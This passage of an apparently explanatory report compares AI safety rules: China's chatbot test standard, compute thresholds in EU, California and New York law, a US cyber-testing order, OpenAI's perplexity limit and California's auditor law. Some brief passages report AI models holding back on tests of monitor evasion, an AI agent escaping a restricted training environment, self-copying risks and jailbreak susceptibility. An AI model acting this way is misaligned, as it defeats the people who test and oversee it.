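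The link was more explicit in the standard's predecessor, TC260-003, named after the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Under that document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), companies were to assess themselves against it when they filed and hand in the report. A company could use a different safeguard if it proved the effect was the same. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has kept its influence through TC260's documents instead of rushing to issue new binding law.

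### The questions and the marks

Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people, including defamation and danger to health. The last two, seriously inaccurate content and useless content, mainly concern sensitive services such as medical information.

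An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31. The 90% mark is in the body of the standard, and Appendix B, which is "for reference", gives the method:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | the same 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
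| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The main bank must cover every language and content type the service offers, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The tester draws both samples at random. The software may be a list of keywords or a classification model, which sorts answers into categories. Appendix B does not specify who employs the human judges. A model must reach all four marks to comply.

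The questions a model should refuse must cover the same 17 risks. The questions it should answer include many on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refused everything would do well on the first three tests but fail the fourth.

### What a score of 90% proves

Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 900 of 1,000 questions. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval for its true rate of acceptable answers runs from 88.0% to 91.8%. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the interval for the model's score on the whole bank narrows to about 88.7% to 91.3%. If many of the bank's questions are alike, there is more uncertainty about how the model would do on questions outside it.

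The tester compares the score with the pass mark without allowing for chance. With a large question bank, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% would reach 90% in about one sample in six. Appendix B doesn't limit how many samples a provider may draw, and with five fresh samples the same model would have about a 60% chance of passing at least once. To be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 90%, a regulator would have to require a score of 91.6%, or at most 84 unacceptable answers in 1,000.

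A model can pass with up to 10% of its answers unsafe. Wren gave no harmful answers to 520 requests, but it could have given 52 and still met this mark. The unsafe answers can also all concern the same few risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health, so a model could answer all 20 dangerously and lose only one percentage point. The refusal tests might not detect this, because that risk is not among the 17 that their questions must cover. A model could also fail all 50 questions on each of four political or discrimination risks and still score 90% on the whole bank.

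Providers can also make the test somewhat easier. The minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, so a provider using the smallest bank can choose the other 870 freely. If it chose questions that the model always answers acceptably, the model could fail nearly 18% of the compulsory ones and still reach 90% overall.

The refusal marks are stricter but rest on smaller samples. A model that refuses exactly 285 of 300 questions has a failure rate between about 3% and 8%. As few as 20 of the 500 questions in that bank, or 4%, can cover a given risk. If only 20 cover promoting terrorism, a model that answered all of them and refused all the others would usually pass this test.

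### Why the score is not a rate of harm

The 90% mark applies to a bank of questions about the 31 risks, while most people want help with homework or a letter, so it does not measure how often users get a bad answer. If, say, one request in 200 resembled the questions in the bank, a model that failed 10% of those requests would give an unacceptable answer to about one request in 2,000 overall. For someone seeking dangerous instructions, the rate could be far higher than 10%, because that person sends mostly harmful requests and can keep rewording them.

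The score also depends heavily on who writes the questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a Fudan University laboratory gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o a rate of 7.1%. The laboratory may have defined compliance differently from the standard, but a leading Chinese chatbot fell well short of 90% on an outside laboratory's questions. GPT-4o's score is hard to interpret as a measure of danger because it probably reflects mainly the political questions.

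Users don't see exactly what the testers judged, either. The 90% pass mark applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A service may add filters that block or replace a bad answer before it reaches the user, and the provider must also screen what users type. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, a test of three Chinese chatbots, describes real-time censorship of politically sensitive subjects. A service may therefore be safer, or at least more compliant, than its model's score suggests.

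Testing the raw output makes sense in China because several leading developers let anyone download their models, and a downloaded copy doesn't include the filters of the developer's own service. But Woo (2025), in *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers. That is hard to reconcile with a 90% score on raw output, because many of the questions are political. The researchers may have asked about different things, the developers may have released versions other than the ones they filed, or some of the tests may in practice have included the filters.

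### A measured result, and who measures it

The Chinese standard has a clear advantage over Europe's EN 18286 because it requires specific test results as well as a testing routine. Its pass marks are also public, so critics can work out what they allow.

Other countries could usefully borrow the check on excessive refusal. A developer under pressure to avoid harmful answers can make its model refuse more, which would leave a benefits adviser unable to discuss disability or ethnicity. The Chinese test counts such refusals as failures, but a model can still pass with a bland or evasive answer.

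The standard also addresses two gaps in Wren's story. The question bank must include every language the service supports, and the provider must have a procedure for reassessing the model after important updates. But the provider decides which updates are important and reassesses the model in-house.

The most obvious weakness is that providers can test their own products. TC260-003 let a company either assess itself or hire an outside agency. At least three people in positions of responsibility had to sign a self-assessment report, although one person could hold more than one of those positions. The signatures make somebody answerable for a false report without making the test harder.

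A provider also knows the categories in advance and can write the questions itself. The standard encourages developers to build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is sensible engineering, but the standard does not require the provider to keep training questions separate from those used for the final score. A model could learn to handle the questions in the bank without learning to handle similar ones from the public. Appendix B calls for monthly updates to the questions, which would help if the new ones were really different.

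The score mixes political control with protection from harm, so an outsider can't tell what it means. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Appendix A treats harm to the national image as a safety risk alongside terrorism and discrimination. In the smallest bank, 400 compulsory questions concern the "socialist core values" group and only 20 concern danger to someone's health. If a score rose from 90% to 95%, the model might have stopped encouraging self-harm or stopped criticising the government. Separate scores for each of the 31 risks would show which had changed, but a sample of 1,000 might include only ten questions on some of them.

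### How officials test in practice

CAC officials also test models themselves, rather than relying only on what companies report. Euronews (2024), drawing on a *Financial Times* investigation, described them asking models questions about politics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the *Financial Times* that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting". Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the investigation's finding that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI take part in such reviews.

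These accounts favour Sheehan's view of the process as something like a licence, at least for large models in 2024. A hidden official test makes up for some of the weakness of self-assessment, because a company can't train its model on questions it hasn't seen. But if a company can reach every published mark and still fail without explanation, it loses much of the predictability that a fixed mark should bring.

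Companies seem to prepare far more test questions than the standard requires. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions, or 10 to 35 times the minimum. It also wanted 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Woo reported that by December 2025 specialised agencies were helping companies to pass. The agencies may be improving the models or teaching them to pass the test, and a higher score would not show which.

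Local governments also help companies file their models. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing's city government introduced one-on-one guidance for companies and cut the average filing time to two months. By February 2026, companies there had filed 216 models, more than in any other part of the country. A city that promotes its number of filed models has a reason to want them to pass.

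Woo reports that researchers outside China find Chinese chatbots often safer by some measures, with less violence and pornography and less risk of steering people towards self-harm. But Sheehan told Woo that recent testing had also found them easier to "jailbreak" in English than American ones. These findings don't prove that the standard caused the differences, but they are consistent with its design, because the sampled questions measure how a model responds to ordinary requests and the standard sets no pass mark for resistance to a persistent attacker.

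It is also unclear how closely companies follow the standard once they have filed. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) doubts whether firms rushing to release new models will follow such rules. It also says that China often waits months to publish the full text of new AI safety standards. The authorities issued GB/T 45654-2025 in April 2025 and put the text online at the end of June, four months before the standard took effect.

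### New services, old marks

During 2026 China extended filing to new kinds of service. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that rules for AI services that imitate human personality came into force in July, and that seven services running on mobile phones completed filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China added three more phone services and one service that imitates human personality in September and October. Phone services are harder to supervise because the model can run offline. The standard therefore requires a security module on the device, which checks the model's answers and downloads new keywords when the phone is online.

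The first stage of a CAC enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products already on the market, according to a Merits & Tree bulletin. The bulletin also reports that China's main planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law. The revised Cybersecurity Law already has a clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* treats the clause as a sign of political attention rather than a source of new legal requirements.

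The pass marks in the 2025 standard are the same as those in TC260-003, from February 2024, although models have become far more capable since then. The 2025 standard omits TC260-003's warning to providers to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. TC260-003 had set no test for these dangers.

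Officials are still interested in these dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate policy document, discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, including loss of control over AI. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported a third version and a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control and the use of AI in biology. *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the country's regulation, suggests that regulators could redirect the existing registry and self-assessments towards such risks. This would require a different kind of pass mark, because a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon in one answer out of a thousand would still score 99.9%.

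## Test scores and computing power as thresholds in law

A company filing a chatbot in China needs a high score. Other laws use a number to decide which models they cover, and a developer benefits from staying below it because it avoids duties that cost money and may delay the model's release. If the number comes from a capability test, the developer can test for two days with default settings, get a lower score than a determined tester would, and report that score truthfully. Computing power is harder to understate, which is one reason lawmakers in the EU, California and New York chose it as their main threshold.

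### Counting operations

Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations. For most models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training takes about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

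Suppose Wren has 100 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Training then took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With 16 trillion tokens, it would have taken 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, and the model would probably have been only slightly worse. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, so Wren would need more than eight times as much training computation to reach them.

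A developer can estimate the computing power needed to train a model before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against cloud invoices and electricity bills. The figure doesn't depend on anyone's skill with prompts or on whether the model detects that it is being tested. But it measures the computation used in training rather than what the model can do, and developers keep learning to get more capability from the same number of operations.

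In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with no more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, the company later confirmed that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage. One commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. Nesov also guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 reduce the operations needed for a given capability to about a third, so a model that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now need 10²⁶.

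The guess may be wrong, but the disclosure alone is a problem for the American thresholds. Lawmakers chose 10²⁶ to pick out the most advanced models, and some of the most advanced models of 2026 appear to fall below it. The EU's lower threshold probably still catches them, along with many models that are no longer near the frontier.

### How a developer can contest the EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The count is cumulative and, according to a recital, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as the main training run.

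Unlike the presumption of conformity, this presumption works against the developer. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally doesn't present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission designated the model by its own decision, the developer can request a reassessment after six months, with new reasons.

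A developer contesting the presumption will naturally offer evaluation results, and low scores help its case. Suppose Wren's maker reports that the model solves only 20% of a set of difficult programming tasks, of which the leading models solve 80%. The Commission would need to know whether the testers gave Wren the same tools, time and number of attempts as its rivals. Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to do so.

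The Commission may also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include test results, the size of the dataset and the number of users. It can change the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, which the Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission can therefore use computing power to settle ordinary cases with little effort, and use evidence about capabilities to correct the result. This arrangement is better than a fixed threshold for either computing power or test scores, although it depends on the Commission having enough technical staff to notice a capable small model.

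### California and New York: a company's own thresholds become binding

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained or begun to train such a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train a very powerful model and face only the lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about it at release.

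New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same computing threshold and revenue test. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. New York can also fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

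The computing threshold only determines which companies SB 53 covers. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, but it requires each large developer to write and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, what precautions it takes when a model reaches one, and how it uses outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, chiefly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving, for example, biological weapons or a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

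The company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. Suppose Wren's maker is large enough for the law to apply, and its framework promises extra safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of virology problems. If the next model solves 55%, the company can release it without the extra safeguards. If the framework had set the threshold at 50%, the same release would have broken the law. The company itself chooses the test, measures the score and sets the threshold that determine whether the release is legal.

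A lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise little and to use words such as "significant" instead of numbers. Under *SB 53*, a company can also change its framework without convincing anyone that the change is justified, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Still, the law does more than a voluntary promise. Before 2026 a developer could announce strict thresholds, ignore them when a competitor released a better model, and face nothing worse than bad publicity. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that got its 55% by testing carelessly and then described the test as thorough might violate that rule, even though it had kept to its own threshold. And since the frameworks are public, anyone can see which companies have set lenient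 ones.

These rules compare as follows with the federal order described next:

| Rule | What puts a model or company in scope | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Duties to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |
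| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| US order of June 2026 | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold | Voluntary government access before release |

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The US federal government has chosen a capability threshold. An order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The three were the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting officials from the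 White House, CISA and the Department of War.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with the industry. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and the two can choose those partners together. The early release is meant to let banks, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release.

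Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer can therefore avoid the process by not taking part, whatever its model would score. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* confirms this reading, and adds that the order creates no new civil liability and doesn't deal with AI governance beyond cybersecurity. A model well below the cyber threshold could still be dangerous in biology.

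Government testing before release predates the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly called the AI Safety Institute, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, CAISI renegotiated those agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. The order doesn't name CAISI, though the departments had to consult the Commerce Department through the head of NIST.

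The government has also acted without waiting for companies to volunteer. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on the models' security before they returned, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. What happened to Anthropic's models would presumably influence a company deciding whether to join the voluntary process.

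### What is known of the August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was finished on time, but would not disclose its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

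Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop*. They said that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model (one the developer doesn't let others download) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of their use. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release, which reduces the risk that the tested model differs from the released one.

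The framework excludes open models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it, but can't recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so on safety grounds alone, open models have the greater need for review before release. The exclusion makes more sense if the main purpose is to give defenders a head start, because a month of private access is easier to arrange with a company that controls its model. It may also reflect the administration's wish not to burden open developers. Yet *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published.

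### Can a secret test build trust?

Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that the purpose of an outside evaluation is to tell the public whether a laboratory's safety claims are sound. If nobody outside knows the criteria, the evaluators or the results, people have to take the government's and the company's word for it. They may also suspect that the result depended on whether the company had friends in the administration.

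There are good reasons to keep some details of tests and thresholds secret. Attackers could learn which methods work from a set of realistic hacking tasks, and what to use a model for from a list of the tasks it had solved. Developers could train a model on published tasks, which would spoil the test. A developer that knew the exact threshold could also aim for a score just under it.

Londoño accepts that officials should withhold information that would help an attacker, but sees no such danger in publishing the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. This seems right. Universities publish an exam's syllabus and marking rules while keeping the questions secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, and the White House official's only defence was that the government doesn't have to publicise everything that is unclassified.

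Secrecy also makes it harder to find mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff who evaluate such technology. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would add delay and expense. But it could check the method without revealing the questions, which would address much of Londoño's complaint.

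### A review with no legal effect

The government's review gives a model no legal status. The order doesn't provide for a certificate or create a presumption that a reviewed model is safe, and under Section 5(c) it creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer doesn't need permission to release its model, and one that cooperated for 30 days couldn't use the order to demand it.

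Londoño asks whether a company the government had approved could still be liable for a false safety claim. Nothing in the order protects the company. In a lawsuit, it could try to use the review as evidence that it had been careful. That might impress a jury, and the other side would find it hard to question a classified test.

People are still likely to read a review as approval. If a newspaper reports that the government had a model for a month and that the company then released it, most readers will assume that officials found nothing seriously wrong. The officials may have found serious problems and used the time to warn hospitals. A salesperson could easily present "covered" as a sign of government confidence, even though it means that a model is unusually good at hacking. A developer whose model was not covered could as easily advertise that the NSA had found it harmless. Both claims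 would be hard to check because the threshold is classified.

### Perplexity as a limit

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of threshold, which developers would agree not to cross until they could show that they had adequate safeguards. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing it on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a post about keeping people in control of AI.

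To measure perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

A lower loss means better prediction. If the loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with a loss of 0.9 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 41%, and one with a loss of 0.7 about 50%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

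Perplexity has some clear advantages over a benchmark. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Using it also does not require anyone to guess in advance which dangerous ability to look for. Testers measure perplexity on the raw model, before it is trained as an assistant, so the result depends much less on their skill at getting answers out of the model.

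The limit might not last long, though. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI around 11 months at the earlier pace but would take less than seven weeks at the later one, which leaves companies very little time to agree on new safeguards.

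Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Japanese news report, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

The most serious is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to reason, write code and act as an assistant. The report sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses:

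| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also argues that developers could shift the measured loss by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. A company near the limit would want its model to predict the test text badly, and could leave similar text out of the training data. The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make a model more capable. Lorica reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could spend the waiting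 time finding better training methods.

Companies can't yet compare their figures either. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, also points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the other divides it into 130, its loss is 0.69 per token, and it appears to have reached the range that Pachocki warns about. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would easily fix the token problem, provided that everyone uses the same text.

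The two companies disagree less than this list suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan objects mainly to relying on loss alone. Anthropic would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would catch a model like o3, but it would also bring back a problem that perplexity mostly avoids, because a test of whether a model can evade monitoring gives a reassuring result if the testers don't try hard or the model holds back.

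Neither company has proposed a law. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. They said that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a restricted training environment, and that this had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They argue for a shared limit because a company that pauses alone is at a disadvantage while its rivals continue. That disadvantage also gives any company close to the limit a reason to choose the test that puts it furthest away.

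## Outside auditors and the legal protection a pass can bring

An obvious way to stop companies from choosing tests that make them look good is to have someone else do the checking. Illinois will soon require this of the largest AI developers, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. California lawmakers considered going further and giving companies that passed an outside assessment some protection in court. Outside organisations that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

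### One lawsuit under four rules

Suppose Tomás Vega, a cleaner in an American city, asks a household-advice app in Spanish whether he can mix bleach with an acidic descaler. The app runs on Wren 2.1 and tells him he can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages his lungs, and he sues Wren's maker. In its defence, the maker presents the certificate for "resistance to harmful use", which is based on the 520 English requests about fraud and malware.

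In an ordinary negligence case, Vega must show that the maker owed him a duty of care, that it didn't take reasonable care, and that this caused his injury. Suppose the maker had received three complaints about similar advice in Spanish and ignored them. How much the certificate helps the maker depends on which rule the state has adopted.

Some states might require the maker to hire an outside auditor, with a possible fine if it doesn't. A maker that passes has complied with the audit law, but passing doesn't mean it met its duty to Vega, and the jury can weigh the auditor's report against the other evidence. The audit might even help Vega, because an auditor who read the company's records could have found and recorded the three complaints.

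If the seal is voluntary, the maker can show it to the jury as a sign of care, but Vega's lawyer can answer that nobody tested advice about chemicals or any question in Spanish. Given the complaints, Vega would probably win. The seal helps the maker more in selling Wren to buyers who look for such marks than in defending itself in court.

Under a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes that the maker was careful until Vega brings evidence that it wasn't. This is a modest change, because an injured person already has to prove carelessness in a negligence case. It matters most when the injured person has little evidence. The three complaints should be enough to rebut the presumption, but if Vega's lawyer never finds them, or Vega can't afford an expert to explain how a careful developer would have tested, a judge may end the case before a jury hears it. The presumption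 would do little to protect the maker against a claim that doesn't depend on whether it was careful, such as one that the product was defective.

A full safe harbour would defeat Vega's claim even if he proved everything he alleges, including that the maker ignored the complaints and that the laboratory tested for something else. He could only argue that the certificate didn't apply, perhaps because the app used a different version of Wren, or that the case fell under an exception such as deliberate wrongdoing.

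The EU's presumption of conformity mainly binds regulators, who have staff and can demand documents. In a personal injury case, a presumption or safe harbour instead works against the claimant, who may have no staff and no power to demand documents.

### SB 813 loses its safe harbour

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as a safe harbour in March 2025. California's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have an affirmative defence unless there was intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's account is correct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this "civil immunity" and argues against it because it would make people less likely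 to be compensated for losses that others caused and give companies less reason to be careful.

The committee's analysis also raises doubts about the certifiers. An applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not modify the plan it submitted. An applicant could write its plan for one part of the market, but the designation did not confine it to that part, so a body that specialised in medical software could have certified Vega's app. The bill's sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify (in California, an outside organisation can propose a bill).

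Each certifier had to state the scope and duration of its certificates and how large an update would require a new one. But the defence required only that the product had a certificate at the time of the injury, not that anyone had tested for the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered. A certificate based on a malware test could therefore have defeated a claim about bleach.

By May 2025 the defence had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It would still have applied only if the defendant had a certificate when the injury happened, according to the bill's digest as reproduced by Plural Policy. A plaintiff could at least have challenged the certificate by pointing out what the test had left out. The committee held the bill back on 23 May, and it went no further that year.

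McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 with a new state commission that would designate IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still describes IVOs certifying products, but its list of the bill's provisions no longer includes protection in court. Unusually, the opponents included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", a fair criticism because legal protection had been the main incentive.

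The bill changed again in the summer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a version in which the commission would write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceeded it. Lawmakers removed both the commission and its standards on 24 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rest of the bill on 9 September.

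### What survived

The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour and no presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Judges generally admit evidence that bears on a disputed question, so Wren's maker could probably have shown a jury a careful outside audit even without this clause. The clause makes the audit's relevance harder to dispute, but it doesn't change what Vega would have to prove.

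The clause may not even favour the maker. It concerns "the fact that an audit has been performed" and does not mention the result, so Vega could use an unfavourable audit just as easily. It also covers only audits done to an "identified" standard. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group for software companies, objected that the bill did not settle who identifies a standard, or how. Until the state settles this, courts may have nothing to apply the clause to.

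The law also does not require developers to have an audit. The Business Software Alliance still expected companies to feel pressure to get one, since a developer without an audit might look careless beside one that had paid for it. It wanted the bill to bar plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit to establish negligence. The enacted text is narrower. It rules out liability based "solely" on failure to comply with a standard, so Vega's lawyer could still mention the missing audit alongside other facts.

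The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. An applicant must describe the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and the agency must consider the applicant's expertise and independence. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and changes in its funding. The law does not task IVOs with certifying anything, and it provides that nothing in it amounts to the state's endorsement of an AI system.

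Accounts of the law began to omit these limits almost at once. CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, although SB 813 expressly does not require audits. GovBuddy's summary, printed above the enacted text, still describes the commission that lawmakers had deleted from the bill.

### A register of auditors

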